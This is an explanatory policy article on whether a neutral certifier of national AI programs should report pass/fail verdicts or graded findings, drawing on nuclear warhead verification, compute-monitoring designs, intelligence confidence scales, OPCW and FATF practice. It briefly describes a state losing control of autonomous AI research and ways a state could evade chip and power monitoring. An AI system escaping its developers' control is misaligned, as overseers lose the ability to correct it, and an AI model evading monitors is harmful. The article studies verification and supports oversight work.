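# Pass/Fail Verdicts or Detailed Findings: What a Neutral Certifier of National AI Programs Should Report

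## What a neutral certifier would certify, and for whom

A neutral certifier of national AI programs would be a third party that inspects one state's AI program and tells a rival state whether the program keeps to an agreed limit. No such body exists as of December 2026. Its work would be a form of AI verification, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Inspectors would gather evidence from chips, power meters, computer records and people, then decide how much of it to pass on. They could report only a pass or fail, hand over the whole file, or share something in between. The choice matters because the state that receives the report may be deciding whether to attack.

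### Why a state might attack a rival's AI program

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known argument that states would do this. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The three argue that if a rival were turning a lead in AI into lasting dominance, any great power would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, and would carry out the threat if it had to. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

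Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) set out the steps of the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. A state with sole control of superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on promises. In their example, American assurances of peaceful intent would not reassure Russia. The lead could also grow suddenly through "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research that AI systems carry out with full autonomy rather than as assistants to people. They think a state that got there first could pull away from a competitor that had been only months behind. That state might also lose control of the process, so even its allies would have reason for alarm. An attack would probably work, because frontier data centers are large, hot and hard to put underground, security at most AI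 labs is lax, and chip supply chains are fragile.

The possible attacks range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to physical strikes, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a last resort. "Preventive action" means any attack, sabotage or other coercion meant to stop a rival before it grows stronger.

Several critics doubt that such a standoff would be stable or even arise. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are only months apart. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, before rivals could respond; Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years. Iskander Rehman of the research organization RAND and colleagues warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence about a rival's progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a different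 problem. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of a missile strike.

The case for a certifier holds whichever side of this dispute is right. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility could plausibly push states into early or mistaken escalation, though they deny that MAIM is to blame. A state with a restrained program therefore has a reason to prove its restraint, since a rival that cannot see the program may attack it for something it is not doing. The rival also benefits, because it avoids the costs and dangers of a needless attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence should develop into verification, but they doubt that states will hurry to set it up without the threat of sabotage.

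The simplest way for a country to prove restraint would be to open its AI program to its rivals, but the details that reassure a rival might also help it plan an attack. Researchers call this the transparency-security trade-off.

### What the United States and China have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, and on a bilateral channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ little except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council calls it "AI".

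The channel resembles a Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify its use and what notice each side would give the other. On a hotline, each government reports on itself and nobody inspects anything. Washington may not want more than that. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, as insisting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Washington could easily see a foreign inspector in American data centers as a step in that direction.

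The US and China continued to discuss AI in November but published little text. On November 11, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik International, reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the dialogue had begun. Eight days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, their third meeting that year according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's official account had one line on the subject, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), which was that the countries should coordinate against security risks and keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,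 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of this sets up a certifier or would give one much to do, because "human control" comes with no number, site or date that an inspector could check. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) address that gap in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a research paper that does not itself create an institution. The Safe AI Forum published it on November 24, and its twelve authors include Americans, Chinese and others. They examine how to turn the goals of AI governance into concrete, checkable claims, and they discuss oversight, proof and infrastructure as three complementary ways to check them. They judge that the methods vary in maturity and that workable arrangements will require more research, testing and the involvement of public authorities.

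People inside the industry are also pressing for something firmer. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures for that purpose.

### The three parties and the claim

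A certification has three parties. The inspected state is the one whose AI program is examined. The certifier examines the program and reports on it. The recipient is a state that gets the certifier's statement, above all the rival that fears the program. The certifier might be an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, a third country, a body that the rivals run jointly, or even the AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. However, the UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges that a third party everyone trusts may be hard to find.

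Certification starts from a claim, the precise proposition that the certifier examines. The certifier needs to know what counts as a violation before it begins an inspection, so it cannot work with the degree of ambiguity that Hendrycks and Khoja defend in the red lines that would trigger sabotage. They compare that ambiguity to the way American generals have left open which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response.

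Chip counts are the easiest case because chips are physical objects in large, power-hungry buildings, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. A certifier might be asked to confirm that "the declared sites of State A hold no more than 500,000 advanced AI chips". The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of computing power, and its split between training and use, among the properties that inspectors could verify today or in the near future. But this claim covers only declared sites. Inspectors can count the chips in a hall they are free to enter, but the count will not include smuggled chips or capacity that a developer rents abroad.

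A claim such as "State A has made no undeclared training run above the agreed size" is harder to certify. Limits on the scale of training are central to the draft international agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which would check them by tracking AI chips. But a chip count only puts a ceiling on what a state could have trained. The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one (inference), so the certifier also needs evidence of what they were doing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example of a claim that a given set of chips is doing inference and no training. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm with a stake in the field, is building a pilot system that taps network traffic and recomputes work done on a rack of Nvidia chips, while a national program would have thousands of racks.

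A claim such as "State A does no automated AI research beyond an agreed level" would be the hardest to certify. It is also the closest to the fear behind the arrangement, because Hendrycks and Khoja single out fully autonomous AI research as the activity worth deterring. The same model on the same chips can help a customer write software or help design its own successor, and power and bandwidth monitors fitted to existing chips cannot reveal the content of a computation, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are not good enough to verify them to an outsider. Both rivals would also have to agree on a definition of "level", since AI moves gradually from assisting researchers to replacing them.

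As a narrower substitute, Amodo suggests that the certifier could confirm that the model used for internal AI research is a specific one that has passed agreed tests. This is easier to check but proves less. The same tradeoff recurs across the examples. For instance, a recipient who is given an exact chip count may still be as worried as before about what the chips are used for.

### One inspection, four possible statements

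Suppose that two rivals, State A and State B, have agreed to declare in advance any training run above 10²⁶ operations. State B wants to know whether State A kept to this from January through June. (All the figures are invented.)

State A gives the certifier a list of 31 sites and its chip purchase records, allows tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors into the halls, and lets staff speak to inspectors without fear of punishment. The certifier finds unbroken records and no trace of an undeclared run at 30 sites. At the remaining site, which houses 200,000 chips, the monitors recorded nothing for 14 days in March. State A blames a cooling failure and produces a repair log.

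The certifier works out whether the gap could hide a violation. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the hall performs 10²⁰ per second. Fourteen days is about 1.2 million seconds, so the hall could have completed 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just enough for a forbidden run. Electricity bills suggest that the chips were idle, but the power company belongs to State A. This is an ambiguous finding, meaning the evidence shows neither compliance nor a violation. The certifier must now write to State B, and its report could take any of four forms.

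- A pass/fail verdict, also called a binary attestation, has two possible values. The certifier would write: "Pass."
- A graded statement puts the claim on a scale of several levels, or gives a probability that it is true. "We judge it 90 percent likely that State A made no undeclared run above the limit."
- A detailed report sets out the evidence and reasoning, in confidence, to named states. "Thirty of 31 sites have complete records. At the other, with 200,000 chips, monitoring failed from March 3 to 16. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations was possible in that time. The repair log and electricity bills point to idle chips, but we could not confirm either independently."
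- Staged disclosure starts from a minimal verdict and opens up by agreed steps when a finding is unclear. "No verdict yet. State A has 30 days to give us the hall's internal logs. If the question remains open after that, State B will receive the power records for the days in doubt."

The certifier that wrote "Pass" had to follow a rule for doubtful cases, presumably that a state passes unless inspectors find signs of a violation. Under a stricter rule, the certifier would have written "Fail" on the same evidence.

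### What can go right and wrong

Reassurance is how much a statement lowers the recipient's estimate of the probability that the inspected state is in violation. If State B thought a violation 30 percent likely before the statement and 10 percent likely afterwards, the statement provided 20 percentage points of reassurance. Reassurance is negative when a statement leaves the recipient more suspicious than before.

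Leakage is whatever the recipient learns beyond whether the claim is true. State B asked about training runs, but it would also learn from the detailed report how large one of State A's largest halls is and that a cooling failure may be able to shut it down, which would be useful to a saboteur.

The certifier can also be wrong. A missed violation is a pass given to a violating state, as would happen if State A had used those two weeks in March for a secret run and still passed. A false alarm is a fail given to a complying state, as would happen if State A's cooling really had broken down and the certifier failed it because of the gap. Better evidence can make both errors rarer. With the same evidence, a stricter rule for doubtful cases means fewer missed violations but more false alarms, and a laxer rule does the reverse.

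A missed violation first hurts State B, which has relaxed its precautions and is exposed to the program it feared. A false alarm first hurts State A, which State B may attack even though State A kept the agreement. This can happen if the verdict raises State B's estimate of the probability of a violation above its action threshold, the level above which it would rather act than wait.

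## The case for a pass/fail verdict

A pass/fail verdict would tell State B whether State A kept to the agreed limit without revealing anything about State A's chips, models or power supply. This is its main attraction, because a government can allow a much more thorough inspection if it knows that the certifier will report only the verdict. The verdict is also hard to misread, and it leaves the certifier little room to adjust its wording under pressure from either state.

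Nuclear scientists have worked on pass/fail verdicts since the 1980s. In their version of the problem, an inspector must confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning how to build one. Their main solution is the information barrier, a sealed device that measures the object and shows only a green or red light.

### Why less disclosure could allow deeper inspection

Under the START and New START treaties, inspectors used radiation detectors to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear, but the rules did not call for measuring actual warheads. In *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance* (2020), Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues expect that future treaties may require such measurements. Protecting the weapon's design then becomes the central issue, because an ordinary radiation reading can reveal it.

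AI companies have secrets of their own to protect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which companies would declare their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training and usage data, and code. A company would be unlikely to give those files to a rival government, or to a certifier whose staff that government might recruit. But it might load them into a sealed machine if it could confirm that only a verdict came out. The paper therefore treats a yes or no as the minimum output of a compliance test. Inspectors could ask for more, but the company would then give up some secrecy.

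A short verdict could also make a neutral certifier easier to find. Inspectors who never see the secrets cannot sell them or lose them to hackers, so the rivals only need to agree that the certifier will run the test honestly.

The claim that states would accept deeper inspection in return for a pass/fail verdict is still a prediction. American and Russian scientists were working on information barriers by the late 1990s, yet New START, signed in 2010, did not include warhead measurements. The treaty had other ways to count warheads, so it is weak evidence against the prediction, but no arms control treaty offers strong evidence for it either.

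The other two advantages depend less on what states will accept. "Pass" is easy to translate, and an aide can repeat it to a head of government without changing its meaning. According to the detailed report on State A's silent monitors, by contrast, a forbidden run was possible, but the repair log was evidence that the chips were idle. Two advisers could draw opposite conclusions from that. They could disagree about a pass only if one of them doubted the certifier or forgot what the claim covered. Forgetting is a real danger, since a politician could easily describe a pass for the declared sites as a pass for the whole program.

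A certifier that writes in prose can also soften a sentence to please one side. This is harder if both states have agreed on the exact calculation beforehand and the certifier only runs it. The protection comes from that agreed rule, because limiting the verdict to pass or fail does not remove the pressure on the certifier. If it expects a fail to bring on an attack, it still has a strong motive to pass a doubtful case.

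### How an information barrier works

An information barrier, by the standard definition, is a set of hardware, software and procedures that separates a classified measuring system from an unclassified display. It must keep sensitive data from leaking and give the inspector a result based on authentic and accurate data.

In a typical design, the object's owner places it in a closed container in front of a detector. The detector records a spectrum of gamma-ray energies, which depends on the radioactive materials inside. A computer behind the barrier tests the spectrum against a rule both sides have agreed on, then turns on one of the lights. The inspector sees the container and the light but never the spectrum. No secret data should remain in the device after someone switches it off.

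The rule can take two forms. An attribute test checks whether the object has agreed properties, usually by comparing a quantity with a threshold. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that this turns a secret measurement into a result the owner can share. For instance, the owner may be able to disclose that the mass of plutonium exceeds an agreed minimum, even if the exact mass is secret. Template matching checks whether the object is the same as a reference warhead, or "golden copy".

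An attribute test needs no reference warhead, but it proves only that the object has the listed properties. Template matching proves more, but only if the reference is genuine. One proposal is to take the reference from a randomly chosen deployed weapon, presumably because a country would not rely on dummies for its defense. However, *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) calls how to establish an authentic template an open question, since a full answer would require classified knowledge of how a country has handled its stockpile.

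Several governments have sponsored prototype information barriers. The Trilateral Initiative involved Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). NTI's *Information Protection & Information Barriers* lists a 1998 description of its barrier and a 2001 paper on attribute tests for "classified forms of plutonium". The UK-Norway Initiative paired a nuclear-armed state with one that has no nuclear weapons and must not learn how to make them. Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser report in *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2016) that the barriers from both projects gave a simple pass or fail, and they complain that developers have never settled on a common design.

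Kütt and colleagues built their own barrier around a small commercial computer for about $700. It stores up to three templates and has a light for each, plus one for "no match". They used a sample of radioactive cobalt as the reference object and simulated an invalid object by placing a weak cesium source beside it, which raised the radiation count by about 7 percent. They ran 50 one-minute tests of each. The device scores how far a new spectrum differs from the template. Valid objects averaged 0.004 and invalid ones 0.016, so a threshold of 0.010 separated them reliably. The comparison code is about five lines long, short enough for both sides to read and check.

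### An experiment that needed no trusted computer

Even a simple electronic box could hide something. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of a method that avoids electronic detectors and never records the secret. The method adapts an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston had proposed the warhead version in 2014.

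The method is like laying a photograph over its negative. The "warhead" was a pattern of two-inch aluminum and steel cubes. The team fired neutrons through it at a row of seven detectors, glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets. A neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, so fewer bubbles form behind thicker or denser metal. The object's owner privately measures how many bubbles the object prevents in each detector, then preloads the detector with that many. If the inspected object matches the reference, the preloaded and new bubbles in every tube add up to the number that would have formed with no object there. An inspector who sees seven equal totals, give or take random noise, learns nothing about the cubes, because anyone could have predicted that result.

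In the full procedure, the owner prepares one set of detectors for each object, and the inspector guards against cheating by deciding at random which set goes with which object. Philippe and colleagues give an example with ten objects and a test that misses a mismatch 10 percent of the time. A cheating owner would have a one-in-ten chance that the random assignment hid the fraud and, if it did not, a 10 percent chance that the test missed it, for a total chance of 19 percent of escaping detection. More rounds of testing would reduce that chance.

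The team tested five patterns under a black hood, ten times each. Each detector should have held about 1,191 bubbles after ten runs if the object matched.

| Inspected object | Probability that chance alone would produce a deviation this large |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 0.474 |
| Pattern reversed left to right | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
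| One steel cube replaced with aluminum | 0.013 |

The matching object therefore looked like random noise, as it should, and three of the four altered objects were clearly distinguishable from it. The result for the aluminum replacement was less clear. The experiment shows that the principle works, but viewing metal cubes from one angle at one neutron energy is much simpler than inspecting a warhead. Philippe and colleagues call for tests with nuclear material.

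The secrecy also holds only when the object matches, a limit that matters for any certifier. A mismatch leaves a visible pattern in the detectors, so a fail reveals more than a pass. Philippe and colleagues see this as a possible deterrent to cheating, but it would be less welcome to an owner who failed because of an honest mistake in the preloads.

Work on the idea continues in the two countries that would matter most for AI. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a system that places a mask of unknown composition in the beam, so that inspectors can compare a warhead with the golden copy but cannot infer its design. The paper also cites a recent study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that adds deep learning to a zero-knowledge procedure.

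### The AI version of the sealed box

Both kinds of warhead test have rough counterparts in AI. "No training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations" is an attribute claim, because the certifier compares a quantity with a threshold. "The model on these chips is the one that passed the agreed tests" is closer to template matching, because the certifier compares the model with the approved one.

Baker and colleagues suggest running the test on a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the two sides secure together. Large files can go in, but only a small result comes out. The inspecting side supplies and operates the machines, so it knows they run the right test. The inspected side can tell how much information leaves because it controls the outer room and every outside connection.

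According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has already piloted private safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, using a hardware feature called Confidential Computing. This lets two parties combine their data in a program that both have approved, without showing the data to each other. Such testing is much easier to arrange between a company and a friendly government than between two rival powers, though, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the current hardware is secure enough for rivals.

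The most detailed design for rivals appears in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The design separates the collection of evidence from its evaluation. With State A as the inspected state, the system would work as follows.

1. Devices on the data center's network cables copy the traffic and compute a hash of each piece. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal the data. The inspecting side receives only the hashes, while State A keeps the records.
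2. Later, the inspecting side picks a random sample of hashes. State A must load the matching records into a sealed set of computers inside its own data center, with no connection to outside networks except the monitored links for requests and results.
3. The computers check that the records fit the hashes, repeat the AI computations to confirm that they give the recorded results, and test them against the agreed rules.
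4. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the result goes to both sides in a format they chose in advance.

If the computers find no violation, the result might be only the list of hashes they checked. If they do find one, the result could also identify the suspicious hashes. This reveals slightly more than a strict pass or fail, but not the contents of the records.

Sampling makes the scheme affordable. If 1 percent of State A's records contained violations, a random sample of 500 would include at least one of those records with a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. The evaluation would still have to detect the violation, and finding rarer violations would require larger samples.

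Cankaya wants equipment that technicians can add to existing data centers within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally under 1 percent. These are targets for a system that is still a working draft and that nobody has built as a whole. The AI box is at an earlier stage than the warhead barriers, which scientists have built and tested.

### Who trusts the light?

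The main objection to all of this is that the light is only as reliable as the box that controls it. State A must know that the box leaks nothing, and the inspector must know that the light is correct. MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, point out that either need is fairly easy to meet separately. Meeting both is hard because each side wants to be the last to examine the device before it goes into use. A good barrier adds to the difficulty, since it also hides whatever the inspector might have used to confirm the result.

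Under their remedy, the two sides design the device together, and the owner checks several identical copies. The inspector then chooses one copy at random for the inspection and takes at least one other home to dismantle. Any spares stay under a joint seal, and the two sides test the chosen device together before using it. The owner has approved every copy, and the inspector knows the owner could not predict which ones would go to a foreign laboratory.

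MacArthur and colleagues assume that both sides want the agreement to succeed, which may be too optimistic for rivals considering sabotage. They also admit that how random selection works in practice is poorly understood, and they knew of no comprehensive study of which tests an owner could allow on site. Kütt and colleagues favor cheap, common hardware and open software that outsiders can examine, but their $700 device used a computer whose full design the maker had not published.

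The difficulty grows with the complexity of the box. A warhead barrier can be very simple, whereas an AI evaluation may have to rerun parts of a large model on powerful chips. Cankaya notes that arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The system overview therefore proposes at least three separate sets of computers instead of a shared chip. One would be trusted by State A, one by the inspecting side and one by a third party. Each would evaluate the same records, and nothing would leave unless their answers agreed. Both sides would need to trust only simple optical parts, such as fiber splitters, which they can inspect for hidden electronics.

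This design suits a neutral certifier well, because the certifier could supply the third set of computers. In a two-sided inspection, State B's own engineers would examine the box. If the certifier works alone, it tells State B the color of the light, and State B must trust both the certifier and the device. The arrangement would be more convincing if State B ran one of the sets of computers itself, or could at least take a randomly chosen copy home. The drawback is a possible deadlock, since a disagreement between the computers would block the verdict and start an investigation.

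None of these remedies gives certainty, but they give a pass/fail verdict one clear advantage over longer reports, because State A can check a tiny output for hidden messages much more easily than a long one.

### Who draws the line between pass and fail?

Even a perfectly trustworthy box would need a pass threshold, and choosing one takes judgment even when the objects are metal cubes. A genuine object would by chance produce a result as unusual as the aluminum replacement's in 1.3 percent of tests. A rule that rejects anything below 5 percent would have caught the replacement, but a 1 percent rule would have passed it. However, the 5 percent rule would also wrongly fail about 50 of every 1,000 genuine objects on a single test. Philippe and colleagues leave the choice to the owner and the inspector, and recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests for such close cases. The threshold can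 also affect secrecy, as Reinhardt and colleagues show with a simulated barrier whose "valid" and "invalid" signals reveal much of the protected secret.

More measurements usually settle questions about physical objects, but they do not help if the two states disagree about what they are afraid of. Suppose the claim is "State A has deployed no model that would give serious help to someone building a biological weapon." A certifier can test the model and report whether it scored below an agreed number, but someone has to decide how much help is serious and which score corresponds to it. Baker and colleagues call writing such rules an important unsolved problem. Their work covers how to check that a model scores below a given number, and they say that a separate analysis must establish whether that score is relevant to safety.

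If the certifier sets the threshold, a "pass" hides the certifier's own opinion, and State B cannot tell a comfortable result from a narrow one. This would undo much of the protection against shaded verdicts. The states would do better to set the threshold themselves before the inspection, when neither knows exactly who will benefit. They could choose a cautious threshold where they cannot define the danger precisely, and review it at fixed intervals, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

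The reviews would matter even for a simple limit on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the computation required halved every year, after three years a training run one-eighth the size of the limit could produce a model that once needed the full amount. The certifier would still be correct to pass State A, but State B would have less reason to feel safe.

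Cankaya's example of a whitelist partly solves this problem. Experts from both states would decide which models are acceptable, and the certifier would then check only whether the models in use are on the list. The second step has a definite answer, so it suits a pass/fail verdict. The first step still calls for judgment, but the experts can argue about it openly before anyone's compliance is in doubt. As with the golden copy of a warhead, a mistake in the original approval would carry through to the later checks.

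But a list of approved models cannot show how people use them. Someone or something has to interpret a model's outputs to judge whether they show a forbidden use. Cankaya points to a proposal called *Agentic Witnessing*, in which an AI model reads private files and may return only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error". This keeps the answer short and allows tests that nobody could write as a fixed formula, but outsiders would have to trust the AI model's judgment and its resistance to manipulation. It also abandons a strict pass/fail format, under which State B would see only a pass or a fail even when the AI model was unsure.

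## The case for graded statements of confidence

An AI evaluator that may answer "Unsure" is already using a third grade. A graded statement offers finer grades and lets State B decide how much doubt to accept. The case for grading is that evidence about an AI program is nearly always a matter of degree, and a forced yes or no hides how strong the evidence was.

### Why the strength of the evidence matters

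Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But until research advances much further, states could probably get around the technical layers. Interviews need little new technology, though their value depends on how well accomplices can lie.

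Suppose State B thinks a violation is 30 percent likely. Suppose also that the six layers fail independently, and that each has a 50 percent chance of catching a violation and never flags a complying state. If one layer finds nothing, the probability of a violation falls to 18 percent. It falls to 10 percent after two layers find nothing, 5 percent after three and 0.7 percent after all six. There is no obvious point in this decline at which compliance goes from "not proven" to "proven".

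A pass/fail certifier has to pick such a point anyway. Suppose it passes any claim at least 70 percent likely to be true and issues ten passes. It was 99 percent sure of nine claims and only 70 percent sure of the tenth. If State B cannot tell them apart, the best it can do is assign each one the average risk of 3.9 percent, which is too high for nine of them and far too low for the tenth. A stricter rule would fail the tenth claim, but then State B could not tell a 30 percent risk from a proven violation.

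With grades, State B could match its response to the risk. It might change nothing after a report of "99 percent", but after "70 percent" it might request another inspection, strengthen its cyber defenses or postpone a concession, all of which are much less drastic than an attack. Grades would also show trends. A state whose grade fell from 99 to 90 to 75 percent over three reports would pass each time under the 70 percent rule, but seeing the grades would give State B a reason to ask questions after the second report.

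### What should the grade measure?

A grade can measure the probability that the claim is true, the quality of the evidence behind that probability, or the seriousness of a breach. A certifier that inspected all 31 of State A's sites and one that saw only three might both put the probability at 90 percent. One more record would hardly change the 31-site estimate, whereas the next visit could lower the three-site estimate to 50 percent. A training run 1 percent over the limit and a run ten times over it both break the rule, but the second breach is more serious.

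A single scale that mixes the three can mislead badly. Suppose the certifier reports only green, amber or red on the claim that State A declared every run above 10²⁶ operations in advance. It could reasonably rate each of these invented findings amber.

| Finding | Probability that the claim is true | Evidence | Seriousness of a breach | Sensible response by State B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors at one large hall recorded nothing for 14 days | 90 percent | Strong at 30 sites, weak at one | A hidden run just over the limit | Ask for the hall's internal logs |
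| State A declared a run two days late | Almost zero | Complete | Minor | Complain |
| State A admitted inspectors to only five of 31 sites | 75 percent | Poor | Possibly very large | Insist on access |

If State B learned only the color, it might treat late paperwork as a crisis or 26 closed sites as a nuisance. Three separate entries would prevent this and add only a few words. The certifier can also report the size of a breach and leave the two governments to judge how much it matters.

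Even a plain probability combines the evidence with the certifier's starting assumption. Suppose the certifier first thought a violation by State A was 20 percent likely and, after seeing the evidence, lowered that to 10 percent. The evidence was then 2.25 times as probable if State A complied as if it did not. State B, which started at 30 percent, should apply that factor and end at 16 percent. It can do this only if the certifier reports either the factor or the starting assumption along with the conclusion.

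### Likelihood and confidence in American intelligence reports

American intelligence agencies have tried to separate the first two measures for years. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also known as ICD 203, requires analysts who express a likelihood in words to choose from fixed terms, each with a range of percentages. The last column of the table applies the same ranges to a certifier's claim of compliance.

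| Term | Probability that the claim is true | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 1–5% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 5–20% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 55–80% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 80–95% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 95–99% |

A certifier could not copy this scale unchanged. State B cares most about the probability of a violation, which varies fivefold within the "almost certain" range, and the scale has no term for anything above 99 percent. The certifier's scale would need finer steps at the top and could have fewer at the bottom.

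Confidence is separate from likelihood. It describes the basis for a judgment, including the amount and quality of the sources, and analysts must not state both in the same sentence. A certifier following this rule would write, "It is very likely that State A made no undeclared run. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because nobody outside State A could confirm why the monitors stopped." ODNI also wants analysts to explain what has changed since their last report and, where appropriate, what new evidence would change their view. The levels don't trigger any action, so the reader decides what to do.

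In practice, the separation has worked poorly. The US National Intelligence University reviewed the history up to 2019 in a critique that ODNI released five years later, after a freedom-of-information request (NIU 2024). The October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction used confidence levels without explaining them. Congress then required agencies to express uncertainty properly. Most settled on high, moderate and low confidence, but they never agreed on the criteria, and senior readers were still confused. All gave most weight to source quality, while some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception.

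Part of the trouble is that likelihood and confidence depend on much of the same evidence. In NIU's example, one can sensibly have moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia, but not low confidence that the invasion is almost certain, because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty.

A certifier has an easier job than an analyst who must judge every kind of foreign event. It examines the same few claims repeatedly, so the two states could define its evidence grades by things inspectors can count. Grade A might require unbroken records at every declared site and confirmation from three independent layers, while grade B might allow one gap. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried a similar system in 1976, using percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the sources. The agency dropped the experiment, but a certifier could report both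 measures on one line, such as "90 percent, evidence grade B."

### How chemical weapons inspectors report a finding

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) requires different levels of certainty at different steps of an investigation. In Syria, its Fact-Finding Mission examined whether someone had used a chemical weapon. A finding of "use or likely use" allowed a separate team to investigate who was responsible. That team named a perpetrator if it found "reasonable grounds" to believe the accusation.

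OPCW (2026) applied this standard to an attack on the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita on October 1, 2016. Investigators reviewed over 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples. They found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder, which released chlorine and injured 35 named people. The report goes to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General. The investigators have no authority to make a final finding that Syria broke the Chemical Weapons Convention.

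A finding at this level can still have consequences. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the first such finding, which the Executive Council took up in July 2020. The council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons, among other demands. Syria did not comply, and the member states suspended its voting rights in April 2021.

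The OPCW's approach suits a certifier in one respect, because an uncertain finding of "likely" leads to more investigation and only a later, better-supported finding can lead to a penalty. But "reasonable grounds" comes with no percentage, so State B learns that a threshold has been crossed but not whether the investigators were 60 or 99 percent sure. The process is also slow. The Kafr Zeita report came out more than nine years after the attack, while a state that fears a rival's AI research may think it has only months.

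### Ratings and the grey list in financial regulation

The most developed system of grades comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Assessors from other countries examine each member, which can take up to 18 months according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*. They rate the member's laws against 40 recommendations, from "compliant" to "non-compliant", and separately rate how well its system works in 11 areas, from "high" to "low" effectiveness.

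Keeping the two scales separate has proved useful. CoinGeek, a trade publication, reports that a FATF review found 76 percent of countries had satisfactory technical compliance but only 21 percent were effective. Averaging the two scores would have made many countries with good laws and poor enforcement look mediocre at both. An AI certifier might face the same gap, since a state can issue strict rules on training runs that its laboratories don't obey.

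FATF's ratings help determine how it follows up with each country. Most countries get regular follow-up, those that need major improvements get enhanced follow-up, and those with fundamental problems go through a review that can end in public listing. In the fourth round of evaluations, a country could enter that review by scoring in the bottom two compliance grades on at least half of the recommendations. The "grey list" names countries that have promised to fix their problems under increased monitoring, and the "black list" names those that are not cooperating. FATF thus grades cooperation as well as performance. This would be useful for AI too, because a state that hands over its logs after a monitoring failure deserves different treatment from one that refuses.

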